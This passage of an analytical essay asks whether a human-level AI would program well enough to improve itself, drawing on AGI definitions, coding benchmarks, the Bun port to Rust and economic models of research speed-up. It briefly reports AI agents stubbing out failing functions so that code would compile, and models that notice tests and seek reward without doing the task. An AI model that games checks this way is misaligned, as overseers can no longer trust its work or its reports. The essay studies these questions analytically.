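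Hall suspected that the average human mind falls just short of universality. He thought a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and noted that roughly 1 percent of the population become scientists or engineers. The two figures agree only loosely, since about 0.4 percent of people score 140 or more on the usual scale. Hall also admitted that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. He concluded that developers would have to raise human-level AIs to the level of research scientists, and assemble a community of them, before self-improvement could continue without limit.

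Even if Hall was right that universal minds are possible, being universal wouldn't mean that a seed AI already has more design skill than it needs on the day it reaches human level, as the claim requires. A universal mind can eventually acquire any design skill, but it may still have to learn how to make its next improvement, and Hall doesn't say how long that would take.

### Chollet's argument from civilization

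François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, thought it was a mistake to compare an AI with any individual. In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", he argued that no single human brain could design an intelligence greater than its own, though billions of brains might do so over a very long time, with the help of books, computers, mathematics and science. He saw an AI more intelligent than any one person as one more contributor to civilization, and concluded that such AIs could not develop AI greater than themselves, "no more than any of us can."

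*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with aids such as technology. In the notation used here, *H* belongs to a civilization with all its tools, so an AI could equal any person alive and still have a *P* far below *H*.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that every child has to learn from scratch, while an AI could copy what another AI knows. Much of what Chollet credited to civilization is also written down. An AI that can read would inherit the mathematics, the research papers and the software, including Chollet's own Keras library. It would have to work out for itself only what people keep in their heads, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running, though that may be a large part of the skill.

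A faster mind could also do more with this inheritance. Hall estimated that an AI running at a thousand times human speed would produce a human lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks, or about 25 lifetimes' worth in a year. Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on computers, progress might be 50 times as fast. Nobody has measured this, but even a fivefold gain would support his point against Chollet, who had written that brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI.

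Yudkowsky also cited a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people, who discussed their moves online with guidance from four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this to show that human minds combine badly, because people can convey so little to each other through speech. But one person can hold a whole chess position in mind, which may not be true of the design of a large AI system. Kasparov was also the best player in the world, while an AI that only matched a typical contributor to AI research would be more like one of his thousands of opponents.

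AlphaGo Zero is a more serious problem for Chollet. This program from the AI company DeepMind taught itself the board game Go in three days, without studying any human games, and went far beyond what people had learned about it. Yudkowsky asked why AI design should be different. One possible answer is that the rules of Go determine who has won, so the program could play millions of games and learn from each result, while nobody has an equally quick and certain way to test whether one AI design is better than another. AlphaGo Zero also surpassed every Go player without acquiring any ability to design Go programs. Its success therefore refutes the general rule that a single system can't outdo a civilization, but leaves open whether the rule holds for designing AI.

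Even if an AI equal to one person couldn't replace the community, it might not stay at that level for long. In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky described all human minds as compressed into a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, which suggests that an AI might pass quickly from the average adult to the best researcher. Game-playing programs have improved at such different speeds that they don't show how quickly this would happen. AlphaGo Zero went from beginner to champion within three days of training, but chess programs took 30 years to go from beating an amateur in a tournament in 1967 to beating Kasparov in a match in 1997.

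### A thousand copies or a thousand researchers?

If the AI equals one good researcher, its makers could run many copies of it. Whether the copies could replace a research community depends on what the work requires. Suppose a project is stuck because everybody accepts a false assumption, and each researcher independently has a 1 percent chance of questioning it. The chance that at least one of 300 researchers questions it is about 95 percent. If 300 copies of the AI think exactly alike, the chance remains 1 percent, because either all of them question the assumption or none does.

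Real copies would fall between these extremes. Developers can give them different instructions or add randomness to their choices, but copies that express themselves differently may still share the same assumptions. Hall's paper suggests a more thorough method. He thought that the bias in people's general learning ability comes from experience and isn't fixed in any direction. If an AI learns in the same way, copies that spend years on different subjects, such as physics and biology, should end up with different assumptions. But they would no longer share all their knowledge, and would have to explain things to one another as people do.

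A varied community doesn't always use its variety well. Hall's example of a scientist who worked against his field's orthodoxy was Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents drift. Most geologists didn't accept the idea until the 1960s. A community of AIs might give an unpopular idea a fair test much sooner, if the test took only computing time. Much research, such as repeating an experiment with slightly different settings, needs no unusual ideas. Copies of an AI could replace people almost one for one in that work. They would help least when the next improvement depends on an idea that none of them is inclined to have.

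### An average of ten abilities

To match people "in general", an AI has to match them across many abilities, and what that means depends on how the abilities are combined. Suppose a test scores ten abilities, with the human standard set at 1 for each, and human level means an average of 1. If the AI scores 3 for programming, the other nine scores must add up to 7, an average of 0.78. The AI is then at human level overall, although its programming score is nearly four times its average for the other nine abilities, and it is worse than people, on average, at those nine. An AI that scored 10 for programming and zero for everything else would also count as human level.

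The rule allows an AI to have a lead in programming but doesn't require one. An AI that scored only 0.5 for programming would still reach human level if it averaged 1.06 on the other nine abilities. What the 3 means also depends on whose programming counts as 1. Three times the skill of an average adult is probably still a beginner's skill, while three times that of a professional would be extraordinary. The test also doesn't include the required skill, *R*.

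A real definition comes close to this example. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common name for AI at roughly human level or above, as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its test covers ten abilities, each contributing at most 10 percent to the score, and 100 percent means AGI. A system therefore can't reach the full score by making up for weakness in one ability with excellence in another.

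Averaging still hides weaknesses when a system falls short of the full score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an exceptional result in one area can conceal the complete absence of another. Storing long-term memories is one of the ten abilities, so a system could score 90 percent without being able to do it at all. A stricter rule would use the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, so that a single zero makes the total zero. In the example above, with programming at 3, the other nine scores would need a geometric mean of 0.89, instead of an ordinary average of 0.78.

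Programming is not one of the ten abilities in the definition. Programmers use some of the ten, including mathematics, reading and writing, and several kinds of memory, but a system could earn full marks without being tested on software design.

The same is true of *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind. It describes a system by its results on ten mental faculties, such as attention, reasoning and learning, without combining them into one score. It compares the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school, and distinguishes a system above the median on all ten faculties from one in the 99th percentile on all ten.

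Even the higher standard might leave out the people who matter most for self-improvement, those who could do the work of a leading AI researcher. If one adult in 100,000 could do that work, a random sample of 1,000 adults would have about a 1 percent chance of including such a person. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that no practical sample is likely to capture the full range of human ability.

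### The last ability to reach the human mark

Human level could instead mean that the AI at least matches humans in every ability. It may then have passed them in programming long before its last ability catches up. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Kinds of Minds* calls AIs at this stage "diahuman", from the Greek for "through", because their abilities cross the human range at different times.

Suppose that programming reaches human level three years before the last ability does. One way to track its growth over those years is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows 512-fold in three years, and an AI that began with eight-hour tasks would end with tasks of about two working years. If it doubles every seven months,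 it grows about 35-fold, and the same AI would end with tasks of about seven working weeks.

The three-year gap and both growth rates are assumptions, although the rates resemble those measured for recent language models. With a one-year gap, the horizon would grow eightfold at the faster rate and about threefold at the slower one. A horizon 512 times as long doesn't make the AI 512 times as skilled.

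Under this definition, a human-level AI will have a lead in programming unless programming is among the last abilities to arrive. Existing systems have the uneven profile that the example assumes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which examines several definitions of AGI, notes that the systems evaluated in 2025 failed the well-educated adult test because, despite their extensive knowledge, they had severe weaknesses, notably in storing long-term memories.

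The size of the lead also depends on what the definition includes. The psychologist Gary Marcus has proposed that an AGI should be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. If human level required that, AI might reach it years later and with a much larger lead in programming, though only the definition would have changed.

None of this guarantees a margin. Either AI in the example might manage the next improvement if it needs seven weeks of work, but neither could do so reliably if it needs ten years of work that can't be divided into smaller tasks. *R* may also have risen during the three years, as the easier improvements were used up.

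The later date also makes the claim less interesting. An AI that has programmed better than people for three years has had three years to start improving itself. If it still lacked the skill to do so, learning to recognize voices as well as people do would not give it that skill.

### Does intelligence have a single scale?

Some philosophers doubt that an AI ever has to reach "human level". In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are so many possible goals and environments that nobody can list and weigh them without making arbitrary choices. They write that one formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another, about equally plausible, gives a very different number.

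They call AI a "strange intelligence", one that is superhuman at some tasks, subhuman at others, and prone to mistakes few people would make. They expect AI systems to become broadly capable without ever resembling people overall. If so, there is no definite date at which a seed AI reaches human level until somebody chooses a formula for combining its abilities into an overall level.

The writer Kevin Kelly went too far in calling "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, in an essay that The New Atlantis summarized with approval. An example from Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet shows why, using three ways of predicting a coin that may be biased. A fixed rule always gives heads a 73 percent chance. Laplace's rule of succession learns from past tosses, giving heads a chance of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After a couple of hundred tosses, Laplace's rule does almost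 as well as the fixed rule if the true chance of heads is 73 percent, and far better if it is 7 percent. The third predictor, a person, can also notice a repeating pattern, such as one head followed by two tails, where Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads.

In this sense, each predictor is more general than the one before, because it does nearly as well wherever the earlier one succeeds and also succeeds in more places. This comparison doesn't require a single scale, but it works only when one mind is at least roughly as good as the other almost everywhere. It can't rank a person against an AI that programs better but remembers worse. So it fails when two minds are about equal overall, which is the case the claim is about.

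*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) rates how well a system performs separately from how many tasks it can do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, respectively, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The comparison is always with adults who have the relevant skill, so a Competent AI programmer is at least as good as the median human programmer, not the median adult.

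A general AI reaches a given level if it performs at that level or better on most non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues don't say exactly what proportion of tasks is required, but they expect it to be very high and probably less than 100 percent. A Competent AGI might therefore be a superb programmer, or programming might be one of the few tasks on which it isn't Competent. For AI design, the relevant skilled adults are presumably AI researchers, and an AI could match the median researcher without matching the best one, let alone a team.

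The claim about the margin doesn't depend on a single scale of intelligence, because it compares programming ability only with the skill that the next improvement requires. But the same difficulty arises within programming. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to mix superhuman insight with surprising errors even within one field. Suppose the next improvement requires the AI to think of a new method, write the code and judge whether the result is better. An AI with ten times the necessary coding skill would still have no margin if its judgment were slightly below what was required, because it couldn't reliably choose the better of two designs. *P* must therefore exceed *R* in each skill that the improvement requires.

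## Do present AI systems program better than they do other things?

A programming lead (*P* > *G*) depends on two comparisons with people, one at programming and one at everything else. Test scores can't show whether there is a lead unless people have taken the same tests. In late November 2026, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, a web page from Snorkel AI, a company that builds tests for AI, also listed the leaders on some twenty other tests. The best system on SWE-bench CLI, which asks for changes to several files of an open-source program, scored 16.6 percent, while the best on a test of legal work scored 46.0 percent. These scores don't show whether AI is better at law than at programming, because each also depends on how hard the test is.

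### Contests and long tasks

At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. The best human team solved 11. OpenAI reported that September that its models had solved all 12 within the same time limit. GPT-5 solved 11, and an experimental model solved the hardest.

These are some of the best student programmers in the world, so the result is impressive. But a contest problem is short, and its statement specifies everything the program has to do. In the clinic software example, a contest would test the tracing and editing but not the decision about what "next week" should mean.

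METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures how well AI systems handle longer work by their time horizon, the length of the tasks they can do. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, in *Automating AI Research*, that GPT-4 could do tasks of about four minutes in 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 12 hours in 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons have doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024.

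These figures have several weaknesses. A system with a 12-hour horizon fails half of the 12-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the system with a new hire or an outside contractor, who would need much longer than an experienced employee to do the same work. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of the tasks had estimated lengths between one and four hours, the range in which the best systems were improving in 2025. By May 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above that unreliable with its current tasks.

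Terminal-Bench 4.0, released in August 2026, tests AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps without help, by having them control a computer through typed commands. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks, and by late November Claude Opus 5.5 was solving 64.8 percent of them. The best systems had started at about 34 percent on Terminal-Bench 3.0, released a month before version 4.0. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because for version 4.0 Terminal-Bench's developers removed eight tasks, fixed 19 others and gave agents eight hours for every task.

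Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the ranking of the agents. The test is therefore more reliable for ranking systems than for measuring how good each one is, which a comparison with people requires. Snorkel AI lists no human score for Terminal-Bench.

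### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, AI agents rewrote Bun, a program for running JavaScript software that developers download 22 million times a month. Bun was written in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes. Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5 to move all 535,496 lines from Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude.

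Sumner first spent about three hours with the model working on rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust. The model then worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and Sumner tried the rules on three files. After that, up to 64 copies of the model translated all 1,448 files. One copy wrote the code, two others looked for errors in it, and another corrected them.

At first none of the code worked. The agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed, until the program passed the full set on all six platforms. The set had more than 60,000 tests on one version of Linux. The model's work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner later counted 19 bugs that the new version had introduced, all since fixed.

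An employee of the company that sells the model estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do the same work. His estimate may be biased, but the program exists. Willison (2026) searched the copy of Anthropic's coding tool on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun inside it.

The port of Bun to Rust shows a huge gain in productivity on a task that suits AI unusually well. The old program specified what the new one should do, and the tests checked whether it did. Sumner chose a mechanical translation that kept the old architecture, and he had to correct the process several times. For example, when he asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced the failing functions with empty ones. Gergely concluded in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows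 the code very well and an extremely robust set of tests.

The agents did make some architectural decisions, though on a small scale and with a clear rule for success. Sumner wanted to divide the program into about 100 packages, and Rust doesn't allow two packages to depend on each other. The agents worked out where to put the code that would have created such dependencies, and moved it.

### What went wrong with SWE-bench

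For two years, developers mostly measured AI programming with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the system gets a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. It must write a fix that passes tests it can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Some tests required details that weren't in the problem description, such as a function named `get_annotation`. Others checked for improvements that weren't part of the task.

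OpenAI also found that some of the answers were in the systems' training data, because the projects' code and release notes are public. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original fixes, or exact details of the problems, from memory.

The two faults push scores in opposite directions and distort the results badly. The audit found about 82 faulty problems. Clark reports that Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent, so it failed only about 30 of the 500. It must therefore have passed at least 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers considered extremely difficult or impossible as written. It may have passed some by guessing a project's habits well, but it likely passed many from memory. Clark calls the test a reliable proxy for coding ability. That was reasonable when scores were rising from 2 percent, but near the top, the remaining differences depend largely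 on the faults. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed".

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30 percent of those tasks were broken too, and retracted the recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others let incomplete repairs pass. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

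These faults matter for the lead in programming because public code is easy to copy and memorize. A test drawn from public code may exaggerate *P* more than a test of fresh problems in another field exaggerates *G*.

### Abilities other than programming

Time horizons are comparable across fields because they are all measured in human working time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated them from nine existing tests.

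| Kind of task | Time horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving a car (Tesla's system) | Measured differently | About 20 months |

In this comparison, AI systems were no further ahead in programming than in mathematics contests or science questions, but they were about two years behind in operating a computer. Poor tools may explain some of that gap, since most failures on one computer-use test involved inaccurate mouse clicks. METR also had to estimate how long many of the tasks take people, and it had no tests for the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

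OSWorld 2.0 tests computer use with 108 long tasks. In late November 2026, the best system on Snorkel AI's list completed 44.33 percent of them within 500 steps. The list gives no human score. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people succeeded at about 73 percent of tasks on the original OSWorld and typically needed less than two minutes. That figure is not a valid human baseline for OSWorld 2.0, whose tasks are much longer.

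ARC-AGI-3 puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments and leaves it to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the environments. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI scored about half a percent, a far greater weakness than any in programming. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that on the same day in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard setup, which treats all companies' models alike, and 99.9 percent in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's context.

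The standard result is fair for comparing companies. The better result also matters for comparing AI with people, since anyone who uses the model can add such features. By either result, a weakness that looked fundamental in March had largely disappeared by September, so an estimate of the programming lead can go out of date within months.

AI has improved just as fast at mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. The best score was about 5 percent when the test appeared in July 2025. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected set of 43 problems, and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. There is no comparable human score, but in a 2025 competition on easier FrontierMath problems, teams of mathematicians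 and students solved about 19 percent on average in four and a half hours. On this evidence, AI's advantage over people in this kind of mathematics may be as large as its advantage in contest programming.

Persuasion is further from programming. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI changed minds more effectively than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The study compared AI directly with experts, which most coding tests don't do.

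Whether AI programs better than it does other things therefore depends on which other abilities count towards *G*. If *G* includes operating a computer over hundreds of steps, or practical skills such as driving, AI still programs better than it does other things on average. If *G* consists mainly of mathematics, answering science questions and persuasion, programming's lead is small and may not exist.

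### Code to learn from and tests to pass

The two usual explanations for AI's strength in programming are that developers can train it on vast amounts of public code and that a computer can check whether a program works.

Code can be tested automatically, which matters in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards success. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a computer runs each one against a set of tests, and the training adjusts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. This can happen millions of times without a person reading any of the code. A legal argument or a plan for a hospital ward has no such test, so the reward must come from human judges, who are slow, or from another AI, which may be wrong.

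In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on different mixtures of text and code. Compared with training on text alone, adding code improved programming as much as twelvefold, but improved reasoning in ordinary language by at most 8.2 percent. Code in the training data thus boosts programming much more than other abilities, as expected, since a model learns most about what it is trained on.

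In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), El-Kishky and colleagues at OpenAI compared the company's models by their ratings on a programming contest site. GPT-4o had a rating of 808. The model o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason by reinforcement learning, reached 1,673, and its successor o3 reached 2,724, better than 99.8 percent of human competitors. The models also differed in other ways, so the rewards used in reinforcement learning may not account for the whole increase.

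DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, ran a cleaner experiment for *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training a single base model further using only reinforcement learning with automatic checks. The model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. The same training therefore works for mathematics, where a computer can compare an answer with the correct one, which helps explain why mathematics and programming have improved together.

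However, training with these rewards may improve models less than the scores suggest. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025) compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but with many attempts, sometimes hundreds, the original models solved as many problems or more. The training had mostly made the models more reliable at solving problems they could already solve occasionally. Later models have had far more of this training, so the limit may no longer hold. If it still does, automatic checks would make an AI a more dependable programmer without giving it many new ideas.

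People who use these systems notice the same pattern. The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Gergely quotes on the Bun port, thought Claude Fable 5 did best on "hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions". AI has also become good at writing kernels, the small programs that run an AI's calculations on its chips, but Clark cautions that it is unusually easy to check whether a kernel is correct and how fast it runs.

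Neither cause explains persuasion very well. Models have read plenty of arguments, but a computer can't automatically check whether a person has changed her mind. The causes also don't guarantee that programming's lead will last. Developers can build automatic checks for other tasks, such as filling in a form, and agents' performance on those tasks could then catch up.

### Was Yudkowsky right for the right reasons?

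Yudkowsky predicted that AI would be unusually good at programming, and to a large extent it is. The Bun port also benefited from several of the advantages he had listed. Dozens of identical copies worked day and night, without boredom, on a job that three people would have found exhausting. These advantages explain much of the port's speed, but not why the model could write good Rust.

AI systems learned that skill from code written by human programmers and from the automatic checks. Training may also have produced a small part of a codic modality. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a pattern of activity inside Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to many kinds of mistakes in code but not to typos in English prose.

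Yudkowsky came closer to anticipating the role of automatic checks with his example of the optimizing compiler. Reinforcement learning also relies on a huge number of attempts and a fixed standard, but it uses them to train the AI that writes the programs. He didn't foresee that this training would work equally well for mathematics, so programming has less of a lead than he expected.

The results partly fit his deeper reason, that evolution never prepared people for programming. Compared with people, AI does best at contest programming and mathematics, which our ancestors never did. For a long time it did worst at exploring new surroundings and hitting the right spot on a screen, which people find easy. Persuasion is the exception, since AI now beats the experts at it even though our ancestors presumably argued with one another for as long as they could talk.

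The source of programming skill matters for a seed AI because a sense for code would help with any program, including an AI design nobody had tried. Skill learned from existing code is likely to be strongest on problems similar to those people have already solved, and skill learned from automatic checks where somebody has already decided what counts as success. The next improvement to an AI may not resemble a solved problem or have a settled test of success.

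### Working code and good design

Most coding tests barely cover architecture, which Yudkowsky in 1998 considered the hardest part of self-improvement. The system receives a program whose architecture people have already chosen, makes a limited change, and passes if the program behaves correctly. The tests therefore don't penalize a clumsy repair that makes every later change harder.

Some newer tests try to measure the quality of code as well as whether it works. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* contains 100 tasks of the kind a senior engineer might do, such as adding a feature from a short request. A solution is "basic" if the code works, and "tasteful" if it also meets standards of quality and fits the rest of the program. Claude Fable 5.1 produced basic solutions to 57.9 percent of the tasks and tasteful solutions to 34.7 percent, so about four in ten of its working solutions failed the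 stricter standard. Claude Opus 5.5, the leading model in late November, produced tasteful solutions to 39.3 percent.

Two other tests on Snorkel AI's list come closer to measuring design skill. In LibraryDesignBench, an agent designs a library, a collection of code for other programs to use, and other agents then try to use it. The best system passed 48.9 percent of the time. SlopCodeBench changes the requirements as the work goes on, so poor early choices make an agent's later work harder. The best score was 32.14 percent.

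There are no human scores to compare these with, so they don't prove that AI designs code worse than people do. Plenty of working human code would also fail a test of taste. The gap between the basic and tasteful scores is stronger evidence, because it compares the same model on the same tasks. It suggests that AI is better at making code work than at designing it well. Even the quality scores may be somewhat too high, since Snorkel AI reports growing evidence that newer models recognize when they are being tested and look for ways to get the reward without doing the task.

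Designing a better AI is much harder than designing a good software library. A library's users can find out within minutes whether it works, whereas a new AI design may look promising in a small experiment and fail in a large one. Clark thinks AI can already automate vast parts of AI engineering, but he doubts that it can yet invent radically new ideas such as the transformer, the architecture used in today's language models.

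## Is programming what limits progress in AI?

An advantage in programming helps a seed AI only if better programming produces a more capable mind. Yudkowsky assumed this when he called self-improvement a programming problem, and it was nearly true by design for the AI he planned to build. For the AI systems people have built since, writing code is only part of the work, and other parts may limit progress more.

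### Source code and learned weights

Yudkowsky expected a general intelligence to consist of many specialized subsystems that people had designed to work together. He blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single principle behind intelligence. In such a mind, one piece of code might form concepts and another might recall them. A programmer who thought of a better way to recall concepts could write it, replace the old code and soon see whether the mind worked better.

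He thought neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples, were a poor route to general intelligence. He granted that people could train them on many kinds of problems with enough computing power, but added that "genericity is not the same as generality". At best, he saw them as tools for the early stages of a larger design.

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Their code is fairly short, and nearly all their skill is in their weights, which start as random numbers. During training, the network predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts each weight slightly according to how it contributed to the error. This repeats over an enormous amount of text without changing the code.

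A programmer who wants such a network to reason better therefore can't edit its reasoning directly in the code. She can change the network's structure, the data or how the program rewards good answers. Then she has to train a network to find out whether the change helped, which takes chips, data and time as well as code.

The code has changed surprisingly little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software progress by how much less computing power developers need to train a model to the same ability. Its guess is that the requirement falls about tenfold a year, with a possible range of twofold to fiftyfold. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year the later model's software would be about a million times as efficient. That figure is hard to believe given how little the two models' algorithms differ.

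Better data may explain much of the gap. Developers once trained models on raw web text, but now they filter it heavily and add text written by other models. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from a larger one, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and needed only 3 percent as much computing power to train. Epoch AI isn't sure that better data accounts for the whole improvement, but a seed AI that improved only its training code would miss a large part of that improvement.

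The ordinary code around the network still matters. OpenAI's context-management features raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 without changing the weights. Yudkowsky's picture fits this outer layer of software quite well, because a programmer can read it, rewrite it and test it the same day.

### What AI research consists of

Suppose a team wants its language model to make better use of the beginning of a long document. The work might divide as follows.

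| Part of the work | In this example | Is it programming? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Deciding whether to blame the model's structure or its training data | No |
| Designing the experiment | Choosing which models to compare, and how large to make them | Mostly not |
| Writing the code | Changing the structure and the training program | Yes |
| Running the experiment | Training the models on hundreds of chips | No, though good code shortens it |
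| Obtaining data | Finding long documents whose endings depend on their beginnings | Partly |
| Judging the results | Deciding whether a small gain is real and would survive in a larger model | No |

Obtaining data involves programming because software filters the text and somebody has to build the simulated tasks that reinforcement learning requires. Laboratories also buy a great deal of data from people. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion by August 2025.

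*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. The rest went to the final training of its products. The paper also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model, so programmers' pay can be only part of that third.

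### How much does faster coding speed up research?

Let *f* be the share of a project's working time that goes into coding, and let an AI make the coding *s* times as fast. If the project used to take one unit of time, the other work still takes 1 − *f*, and the coding now takes *f*/*s*. The total speed-up is therefore

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law. For a ten-week project with four weeks of coding, *f* is 0.4. An AI that codes 50 times as fast as people finishes the coding in less than half a working day, but the other six weeks of work remain, so the whole project speeds up only about 1.6 times. If coding takes eight of the ten weeks, the speed-up is about 4.6.

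As in the clinic example, the rest of the work sets a limit, so even infinitely fast coding would raise the two speed-ups only to 1.7 and 5. The value of *f* matters far more than coding speed, and outsiders can only guess at it. Cunningham and colleagues list the split between researchers and engineers among the figures they would like laboratories to publish.

The formula assumes people do the rest of the work at their old speed. But the claim is about an AI that matches people in general, which could also choose questions and judge results. If it did that work five times as fast as people and coded 50 times as fast, the speed-up would be about 8 for *f* = 0.4 and 18 for *f* = 0.8. Most of the improvement over 1.6 and 4.6 would come from its general ability, which it would have even without a lead in programming.

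The formula also assumes that a team needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. But when code costs almost nothing, a researcher can test ten versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to test. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how well one input can replace another. At zero, extra code can't make up for a shortage of other work. At 1, more code can keep raising output without limit even if the amount of other work stays fixed, and above 1, a team could in principle do without the other work.

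*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling that takes this into account. AI does a share α of the research tasks with unlimited computing power, people do the rest, and the elasticity between tasks, σ, is below 1. Research capacity can then grow at most by a factor of

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

With σ at zero, the ceiling is the limit of the simple speed-up formula, which is 1.7 if coding's share of the work is 0.4 and 5 if it is 0.8. With σ at 0.5, the ceilings rise to 2.8 and 25. So if coding is most of the work and can partly replace the rest, the simple formula puts the ceiling much too low. But the higher ceilings assume unlimited computing power, and a researcher who tests ten versions of an idea instead of one needs about ten times as much computing power.

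### When the number of chips is fixed

A laboratory can copy an AI programmer in minutes, but it may wait years for a new data centre. To see what happens when research labour grows and computing power doesn't, economists often use a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution. Let *L* be research labour, *K* the computing power for experiments and *Y* the output of research. With equal weights on the two inputs,

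*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity between labour and computing power. If it is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula simplifies to *Y* = 2/(1/*K* + 1/*L*). When both inputs are 1, output is 1. Multiplying labour by ten raises output to 2/(1 + 0.1), or about 1.8. As labour grows without limit, 1/*L* approaches zero and output approaches 2, so a million brilliant researchers would achieve only a little more than a staff ten times its present size.

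The result changes enormously with the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

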